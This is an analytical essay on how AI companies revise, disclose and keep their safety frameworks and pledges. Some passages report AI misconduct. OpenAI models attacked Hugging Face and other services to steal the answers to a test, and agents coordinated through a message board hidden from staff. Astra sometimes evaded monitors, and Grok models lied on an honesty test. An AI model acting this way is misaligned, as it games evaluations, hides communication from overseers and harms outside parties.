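When companies made a material change to an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75% of the time (230 of 306 cases). Leaving out any one company gives a figure between 67% and 78%, so no single company accounts for the result. But the 75% excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share falls to just under half. Both figures count every change equally, although one deletion can matter more than many additions.

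Some revisions strengthen more commitments than they weaken. In April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and it announced just over half of its changes. Meta strengthened slightly more than it weakened that month and added 57 new commitments. xAI's small revision in December 2025 also strengthened more than it weakened. But Meta also made one especially large concession. Its old framework ruled out releasing a model it rated high-risk, and the new one allows release if mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. Meta stated this plainly in its changelog, and Zhu counts it as one weakening among 81 changes.

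Readers did not reliably learn more from longer explanations. OpenAI listed twelve items in under 2,000 words and did better on the strict rate than Anthropic, which used 14,000. Companies that listed more items tended to leave less out, though eight revisions are too few to establish this.

Only a redline, a marked-up copy of the document, shows every edit. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, and it did so for five revisions but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu checked one of the redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries fully identified only three. The overall rates exclude the redlined revisions, so they make Anthropic's disclosure look somewhat worse than it generally is.

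Companies also replaced nine files without giving them new version numbers. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta made two material ones in March 2025. One limited Meta's whole framework to models that exceed current frontier capabilities. The original had also covered models that match those capabilities.

### Whether quiet weakening points to decoupling

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu uses this difference to choose between two theories. Structural secrecy, in which knowledge gets lost between teams, would explain why a changelog omits many changes, but not obviously why it omits weakenings more often than strengthenings. Decoupling would explain the difference, because an organisation that displays its rules to win support has an interest in describing what it adds and omitting what it loosens.

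The evidence for this is weaker than the two percentages suggest. On the lenient reading, companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether, which is practically no difference. But they more often mentioned the subject of a weakening without admitting that the commitment had been weakened than they did the equivalent for a strengthening. That could be euphemism, and some of the wording looks like it, but the finding then depends entirely on the distinction between "announced" and "partly announced", where the study's coders disagreed most.

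Google DeepMind also accounts for much of the gap. It fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings. Without its two revisions, companies fully announced 65% of strengthenings and 59% of weakenings. Strengthenings were fully announced at a higher rate in seven of the eight revisions, but several of those contain only two or four strengthenings.

New commitments are a more direct test of the view that companies publicise what they add. Companies fully announced 38% of new commitments and 26% of removals, a difference in the direction that decoupling predicts. But a company writing its changelog mainly to win credit would presumably list its new promises, and these companies did not identify most of theirs.

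Even a strong difference would not prove that anyone meant to hide anything. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. Ordinary editing could also produce the difference, because someone who shortens a long section can lose several details without noticing, whereas tightening a rule usually takes deliberate drafting that the writer remembers. If so, structural secrecy could produce more silence about weakenings after all. The published versions cannot show which explanation is right, though internal drafts and emails might.

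### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments. A Claude model made the first pass using a written codebook, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. The model then repeated the coding three times. Zhu reviewed the 249 rows where any repeat gave a different answer, had fresh copies of the model recode them without seeing the earlier answers, and resolved the disagreements.

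Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. Their agreement with Zhu's codes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.9 on whether and how a commitment had changed. Agreement was about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, which is below the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

These checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partly announced, but lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate and the share of weakenings are therefore fairly robust, while the lenient rate depends heavily on how generously the reader interprets a vague changelog. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

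Anthropic makes Claude, and its documents supplied 165 of the 392 changes. Claude does not seem to have favoured Anthropic, because the company's rates are in the middle of the range, but independent human coders should still repeat the work. Zhu held the hypothesis, wrote the codebook and resolved the disputes, but has published the materials needed to check the results. The study has no comparison group. Nobody has calculated the same rate for aviation or drug safety standards, so 64% might be normal for documents of this kind.

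### Edits at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in 2025 while Stelling and colleagues were still scoring frameworks. In February, xAI had committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement immediately, saying instead that it "may" do so. The February document was labelled a draft, which makes the retreat less serious, but xAI published no explanation for this or any later revision. Until June 2026, xAI also made release conditional on a model lying less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. It then replaced this threshold with general language about acceptable risk.

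Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, made several promises harder to check. One threshold had covered AI that substantially accelerated AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The new version kept the substantial acceleration but removed the number and the dates, so outsiders no longer had a specific increase they could try to measure. Google DeepMind told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

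In the earlier version, Google DeepMind also promised to update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) as testing continued. Under the new version, it may update them if it thinks this necessary. The earlier version also named three internal councils that might review the company's decisions, which the new version replaces with an "appropriate governance function".

All of this may leave daily work unchanged, and the three councils may still meet, but outsiders can no longer tell which body is supposed to review a decision. These findings by Stelling and colleagues are not fully independent support for Zhu's results, because Zhu used several of the same edits as reference examples when setting up the coding.

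### Pause commitments at four companies

In July 2026 a panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The panel similarly concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", the most demanding of their promises, and called this moving the goalposts. It still gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, but urged the company to reverse the change to its pause commitment.

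According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. The panel was therefore likely to judge any loosening of commitments harshly, but its factual claim is easy to check against the documents.

| Company | Date | How the condition for holding back changed |
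|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may weigh how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when deciding on release |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | It will delay development only under certain conditions about competitors |
| Meta | April 2026 | It may release a model it first rated high-risk if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate |

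All four changes came within about twelve months. Because Google DeepMind and Meta loosened their promises at about the same time as OpenAI and Anthropic, a company's own growth is unlikely to be the main cause. Three of the four changes mention competitors, which supports the view that competition weakened the promises. Copying may also have contributed, since Meta's revision came six weeks after Anthropic's, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened theirs by then.

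Anthropic had started loosening its promise earlier, in October 2024, when version 2.0 replaced the original pause commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That version also allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve temporary substitutes for the required safeguards. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account, although the company disclosed late tests and other small lapses at the same time.

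Until 2026, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause. If a model in training turned out to be as capable as one that already needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place. The promise Anthropic openly gave up in February 2026 was therefore already narrower than the one it had made in 2023.

### Anthropic's promise to define its fourth safety level

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, "by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise covered both the dangerous abilities that would trigger ASL-4 and the tests that would give early warning of them. The order mattered because a company that writes a test after building a model can choose one the model will pass.

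Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. By then its policy described the abilities that would call for stronger protections than ASL-3 in broad terms, but did not include the detailed warning tests it had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said Anthropic had a defined process for changing its commitments, which required the board's approval. Anthropic could also argue that it had not strictly reached ASL-3, because it applied the protections as a precaution before deciding whether the model needed them.

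Anthropic disclosed the change, but not prominently. The main version history on its website did not highlight it, and readers had to open a marked-up PDF linked from that page to find it discussed. Zhu acknowledges that redlines show every edit without marking which ones matter. The timing fits the prediction that companies drop promises shortly before the promises become burdensome, but it is also consistent with Anthropic discovering, as the next level approached, that its original scheme did not work well.

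### Google's weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that screenshots of the old page showed the deleted list. *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025) reported that the new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

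Google's old pledge not to build weapons was unusually easy to check, because any outsider who learned that Google was building one would know it had broken the pledge. Its promise of appropriate oversight is harder to check, because nobody outside Google can say what would violate it.

When the news agency AFP asked about the change, Google referred it to a blog post, according to Dawn's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). The post argued that democracies should lead in AI development. That is a reason to work with democratic governments' armed forces, and there is a serious case for doing so. But it reflects a different view of what Google should do, so the removal is hard to describe as a correction based on experience with the old rule.

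Google published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day. It therefore appeared to be adding commitments in the framework while abandoning them in its principles, which a reader of only one document would have missed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, had banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

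As a non-profit, OpenAI has to describe its mission each year in a public tax return, Form 990. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that the 2024 return no longer contained the word "safely". He took this as a sign that OpenAI now put profit ahead of safety. Gioino repeated the finding and wrote that the word had appeared in every earlier filing.

That last claim is wrong. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the returns from 2016 to 2024 and found "safely" in only two of them.

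| Tax year | Stated goal or mission | Other words about safety | Free of any need for financial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole | Help the world build safe AI | Yes |
| 2018–19 | The same, without a pledge to share plans openly | The same | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | The same | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | Yes |
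| 2022–23 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same as 2021 | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | None | Not mentioned |

The returns confirm this. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 mentions helping the world build "safe AI technology" but does not use the word "safely". The 2023 form includes both that word and a promise to deploy safe AI. The 2024 form has a single sentence about the mission, which includes neither the word nor the promise.

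OpenAI had used the wording in its 2024 return elsewhere for years, so it did not write that sentence for the restructuring. Its 2018 charter gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", with only a definition of AGI added in the middle. Net Literacy (2019), a charity's website, was quoting the charter's wording by March 2019. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter published that April to oppose the restructuring, quotes the same words from OpenAI's articles of incorporation as the company's legal purpose, which the signatories wanted the state attorneys general to enforce.

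But OpenAI carried over only part of the charter's statement. In the charter's next sentence, OpenAI says it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and the mission in the 2024 return has no equivalent. In its restructuring announcement, which Gioino quotes, OpenAI said that it had rephrased its mission over time to serve the same goal, and mentioned its plan to build safe AGI. Elsewhere in the return, OpenAI still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" when it explains why it set up a safety committee.

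The loss of one adverb is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety. Ebrahim's argument about accountability is stronger. He thinks it will be harder to hold OpenAI's directors responsible for safety if the company's mission does not mention it, although the restructuring agreement includes some safety conditions.

The other deletion received less attention. Every OpenAI tax return from 2016 to 2023 described the organization as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", although that description had been out of date since 2019. Altman signed the return that dropped the phrase in November 2025, the month after OpenAI reached its restructuring agreement.

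## Whether commitments change decisions when they are costly to keep

Companies can loosen a written commitment without changing how they work, or break it without changing the text. A harder test is whether a company keeps a commitment when doing so would mean losing money, time or a customer.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of companies' promises with their conduct. It scored all 16 companies that made the commitments from 2023 onward, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count.

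| Commitment | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Attacking its own models to find weaknesses | 3 |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 |
| Securing model weights | 3 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests | 7 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 |

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 out of 30 points) and Apple last with 13% (4 points). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

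Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% (8 of 48 possible points). Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the other five together earned a little over half the points available to them. Because every indicator counts equally, a company could score zero on weight security and still get 90% overall.

A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories hardly develop models. The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it required little of companies that never built one.

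High scores are ambiguous too, because a company may already have been doing what it promised. OpenAI, for example, was testing models with outside experts and publishing the results before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which readers can't tell from these scores. Many of the indicators, such as a bug bounty or a training scheme for students, also cost a frontier company very little, so the study mostly measures whether companies keep easy promises and publish evidence of it.

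### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its Superalignment team, even though it was short of chips and had a hugely popular product to run on them. Sources told Fortune that the team's allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained of "struggling for compute" when he resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then closed the team, ten months into the four-year pledge.

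It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short of its pledge, because the pledge can be read in two ways. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023. On a generous reading, it promised alignment research 20 units to use continuously for four years. On a narrow reading, it promised one year's use of those 20 units spread over the four years, or 5 units at a time. If OpenAI's total capacity then tripled in a year, the generous reading would require 6.7% of it and the narrow reading 1.7%. A researcher who saw the team getting 2% could not be sure that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

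OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing what it spent on this team and on alignment elsewhere in the company, but it never has. The staff accounts are therefore the best evidence available, and they agree. They also describe a common way for a budget to fail without anyone cancelling it, in which managers keep giving the next batch of chips to something more urgent.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

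OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was that dangerous, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had crossed the warning level on all three of the company's hacking tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to protect any model rated High in cybersecurity from theft and to guard against misuse by customers. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment in place for "large-scale internal deployment", in case a model that is good at hacking attacks the company's own systems. OpenAI said this last requirement did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, and did not claim to have met it.

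OpenAI wrote in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore violating California's SB 53, which took effect in January. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and found them unambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

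OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework's table, which has one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The risk column discusses long-range autonomy, using the words "in conjunction with" that OpenAI later quoted. But the safeguards column, which sets out what OpenAI has to do, doesn't make the requirement depend on long-range autonomy. An ordinary reader would take the requirement to apply to every model rated High in cybersecurity.

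The evidence for the claim about autonomy is also weak. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reports that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. However, the model failed every task in one outside test of multi-stage attacks.

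The stricter reading would not necessarily have delayed the public launch, because the rule concerns use inside the company. But OpenAI's engineers would have had to limit their own use of the new model or finish a better monitoring system first. The existing system checked activity only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. The rule did little to constrain OpenAI, which discovered the ambiguity just as the rule became inconvenient and resolved it in its own favour.

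Google had a smaller dispute of the same kind that month. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. On 12 February it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critique from the Midas Project, reports that Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then later added that it had done further tests and found Deep Think safe to launch. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If Google did run the extra tests, it kept most of its promise, and its only lapse was not sharing the results.

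### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI made a much more precise promise in August 2025, when it ruled out releasing models that lied at least half the time on MASK. For each of the test's 1,000 questions, testers first ask the model something in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and then find out separately what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and flatly contradicts it.

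It is an undemanding limit, since a model could lie on 49% of the questions and pass. xAI exceeded it about a week later.

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% |
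| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version of the test |

xAI gave its reason in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The model was for writing code, and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so the result did not raise "serious concerns". Earlier in the same document, however, xAI says that people can use the model for general chat and that it therefore ran nearly all its usual tests. The threshold contained no exception for coding models. Gallagher argues that loss of control is a bigger worry with coding agents, because they act on computer systems.

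The next case is odder because a partial remedy was so easy to apply. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), adding a few sentences to the model's standing instructions telling it to be truthful cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without. xAI left those sentences out of the version it deployed and recommended that developers add them if truthfulness mattered to their product. Even with them, the mode without reasoning would have exceeded the limit, so xAI would have had to retrain or withhold it to comply.

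Grok 4.1 then passed narrowly, with a score of 49%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can shift a result by about three percentage points either way, so that score is hard to distinguish from a fail. The earlier Grok 4 had scored 43%. xAI says in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that training for honesty reduced lying, but the finished model still lied more often than Grok 4.

xAI repeated the threshold in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with SB 53. The one later result in the table is comfortably below the limit. Legal force may have helped, though xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that the model had simply become better at following instructions. Outsiders know about the breaches only because xAI published its results, and a company that had kept quiet would look better today.

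### OpenAI's pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI's framework contains a much more demanding commitment for models rated Critical. If a model reaches that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

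The question became urgent in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, attacked Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also attacked four other services. OpenAI staff later disclosed that the company's agents had been working together for months before the attack and leaving one another notes on a message board that no employee knew about.

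Several safety experts thought this already met the definition of Critical. Nolan (2026) quoted Calvin in Fortune that month asking whether OpenAI disputed the rating. The company did not answer directly. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the critics, but he pointed out that OpenAI had some room to argue otherwise because of the words "all severity levels". OpenAI later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It gave no rating for the second model in its public updates in August.

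It applied the Critical rating to a different model, Astra, which it says took no part in the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, just after the attack | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused the Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
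| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It rebuilt the isolated environments where it trains models and extended its monitoring to far more of its internal work. The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the run.

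OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. It continued some training and testing under the new controls, along with work on customer products. Whether that kept the promise depends on the word "specified". OpenAI could say that it had specified its new controls by 7 August, so the framework allowed it to continue any work that met them. Someone who remembered only the phrase "halt further development" would have expected a broader halt.

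The delay was also short: OpenAI released the model 27 days after it first raised the possibility of a Critical rating, compared with the three-month delay in the earlier worked example of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI did have better results by then. In a simulation based on the test behind the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI itself judged whether the remaining risk was small enough.

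### Whether the Critical rating caused the pause

OpenAI gave mixed accounts of its reasons. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported. Yet in its own post that day, it listed two developments behind the changes, first the attack and then the evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the two-week pause came after the attack and was meant to harden the company's training systems.

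The first shutdown cannot have depended on Astra's rating, because OpenAI imposed it immediately after the attack. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, which was ample reason to disconnect them whatever its framework required. It also had to deal with reporters, regulators and many angry security experts.

The rating seems to have mattered more in August. When OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical, it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, having previously monitored only training and evaluations. It also put Astra under its strictest security rules, and a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to meet them on 18 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) presents these steps as applying the company's framework. OpenAI would probably have responded in some way without the framework, but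 it gave staff an agreed point at which to act and a reason to act before they were certain.

OpenAI had the same framework in February and August but acted differently. In February it read an awkward safeguard narrowly and carried on. In August it went further in some respects than the framework required, and said it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Part of the difference is that Critical is a higher level than High. The rest is probably due to the attack, which had made a hypothetical danger real and embarrassing.

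The attack also weakens OpenAI's defence in the earlier dispute. In August, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. It now believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but it was not using those safeguards in that part of its research. The February rule might not have helped, because it covered large-scale internal deployment and the attack happened during an evaluation. But if OpenAI had taken the rule more seriously, it might well have noticed the gap.

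Two other pauses by OpenAI, both prompted by problems it had seen, have had less attention. In July, OpenAI described how it had stopped internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods, after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It restored access after writing new tests and strengthening the safeguards. In October, it shelved a launch after a model failed safety tests, giving up a product at least for a while.

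### Anthropic's delays

Before Anthropic had any written framework, it delayed releasing Claude because of its founders' informal strategy. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. By the time Anthropic began offering Claude in March 2023, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and taken most of the market. The delay was probably the most expensive act of restraint in Anthropic's early history. Anthropic explained that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a release would do less to speed up the field.

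In April 2026 Anthropic held back a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to a limited group of companies and organisations that would use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The decision cost Anthropic broad sales of its best model, though it still had some paying users and received a great deal of favourable publicity. The model was also expensive to run at a time when Anthropic was short of computing power, which made it easier to delay a general release.

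Zarkesh says Anthropic also delayed its next large training run in 2026. The company has not said publicly that either of version 3.0's two conditions for a delay applied. These cases suggest that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue or time for safety, but they are poor evidence that a written commitment causes the leaders to do so. The ASL-3 protections of May 2025 are better evidence because Anthropic put them in place under its own rule, although they did not require it to hold the model back.

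### Anthropic's limits on military use

The clearest case of a company keeping an expensive commitment concerned limits on military use, not a frontier safety framework. In July 2025 Anthropic won a US Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million. It allowed many military uses of Claude but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

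Early in 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February, saying the company could not "in good conscience" accept. He argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons with no human in control, and that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it did not intend to use AI in either way, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

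In response, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. This gave military contractors that used Claude a reason to drop it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic's finance chief later told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

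Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the president's order and one version of the label while the case continued. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm but gave more weight to the military's control over its own supplies during a war. Under the two rulings, civilian agencies could keep using Claude, but Anthropic remained shut out of defence contracts.

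The commitment almost certainly caused this decision, since the two limits were exactly what the government wanted removed. No accident had forced Anthropic to make it, and giving in would have been easier. Claude did become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and many AI researchers, including some at rival companies, supported Anthropic's stand. But Anthropic could not have counted on those benefits or known how far the government would go. The feared losses did not stop its growth, and it reported $16.8 billion of revenue for the third quarter.

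Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pause commitment, in the same week as the refusal. The same leaders thus gave up one costly promise and kept another within days. The military limits put some of Anthropic's business at risk, while a long pause would have threatened the whole company. Its leaders also doubted that a pause would make anyone safer, whereas refusing a particular use would at least keep Claude from being used that way.

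### The pattern across the cases

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What the company did | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge | Scarce chips during a product boom | Gave the team much less than it expected, by staff accounts | Other demands for the chips |
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards at High | Less internal use of a new model, or better monitoring first | Said the rule did not apply | OpenAI's own reading of the rule |
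| xAI's honesty threshold | Retraining or withholding a model | Released one model, and one mode of another, above the limit | xAI's view that the result was unimportant, at least for the first |
| OpenAI's halt at Critical | Weeks of delay and extra computing power | Paused some training and delayed the release | The July attack, then the rating |
| Anthropic's military limits | A $200 million contract and possibly billions in other sales | Refused to lift them | The commitment |

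The cost of keeping a commitment does not explain which ones the companies kept. xAI broke a promise that was fairly cheap to keep, while Anthropic kept one that might have cost it billions. Precise wording did not guarantee compliance either, since xAI's threshold was the most precise. The precision did make xAI's breach obvious, whereas nobody can prove how far OpenAI fell short of its computing pledge.

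What a company has to do to break a promise may matter more. OpenAI could let the computing pledge lapse without any announcement, and xAI only had to continue with a planned launch. To keep those promises, someone had to interrupt normal business. By contrast, Anthropic's military limits were already written into a contract, and it would have had to give them up in view of its staff and the press. If so, a promise to halt training is the hardest kind to keep. The only company known to have partly kept one did so just after its models had attacked another company.

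Five cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are also a biased sample, because outsiders mostly learn about commitments that failed badly or that a company wants credit for keeping. When a commitment works well, an engineer might postpone a test or a manager might move a launch date, and outsiders rarely hear about it. Karnofsky's account of colleagues arguing against looser filters at Anthropic is a rare description of this, and it became public only because he was defending the policy.

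The distortion can be large. Suppose companies keep 90 promises out of 100, and outsiders hear about half of the broken ones but only a tenth of those kept. Outsiders would know of 5 broken promises and 9 kept ones, and would conclude that companies break more than a third of their promises. But companies can also hide failures. If they broke 40 promises out of 100, and outsiders heard about one in twenty of the broken ones and a tenth of those kept, outsiders would know of 2 broken promises and 6 kept ones, and would put the failure rate at 25% instead of 40%.

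Companies could reduce this uncertainty by logging each time a safety rule applied, what it required, what staff did and how long the rule delayed them. An outside reviewer could check the log and publish the totals without revealing anything about unreleased models. Wang and colleagues propose a simpler measure, that companies publicly report what they have done to meet each new commitment six months after making it. Either measure would have shown whether OpenAI's February reading of its framework was an exception.

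## How safety commitments affect who joins, who stays and who speaks out

Until companies keep such logs, outsiders will learn how safety rules work mainly from employees, many of whom joined partly because of their company's safety promises. Hiring for a mission helps a company attract people with rare skills, but those people will also hold the company to that mission.

### How a promise affects hiring

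A safety commitment can work like part of a salary. In an invented example, a researcher has an offer of $900,000 a year from a company she considers careful and $1.1 million from one she considers reckless. She takes the lower offer because she would give up as much as $300,000 a year to work at the careful company. Later that company abandons the policy that impressed her, and she would now give up only $100,000 a year to work there. Even though nobody enforced the policy, the company now has to raise her pay by more than $100,000 a year or risk losing her.

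Anthropic's early hiring fits this pattern. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its first employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and it kept using its mission to recruit as it grew. In 2024 and 2025, its job advertisements for salespeople and researchers carried the same paragraph about safe and beneficial AI. Its application form also asked candidates why they wanted to work there, though candidates could guess what a good answer looked like.

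According to the website The State of AI, that reputation still drew Jacob Coxon, an experienced researcher, from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026, a few months before he resigned.

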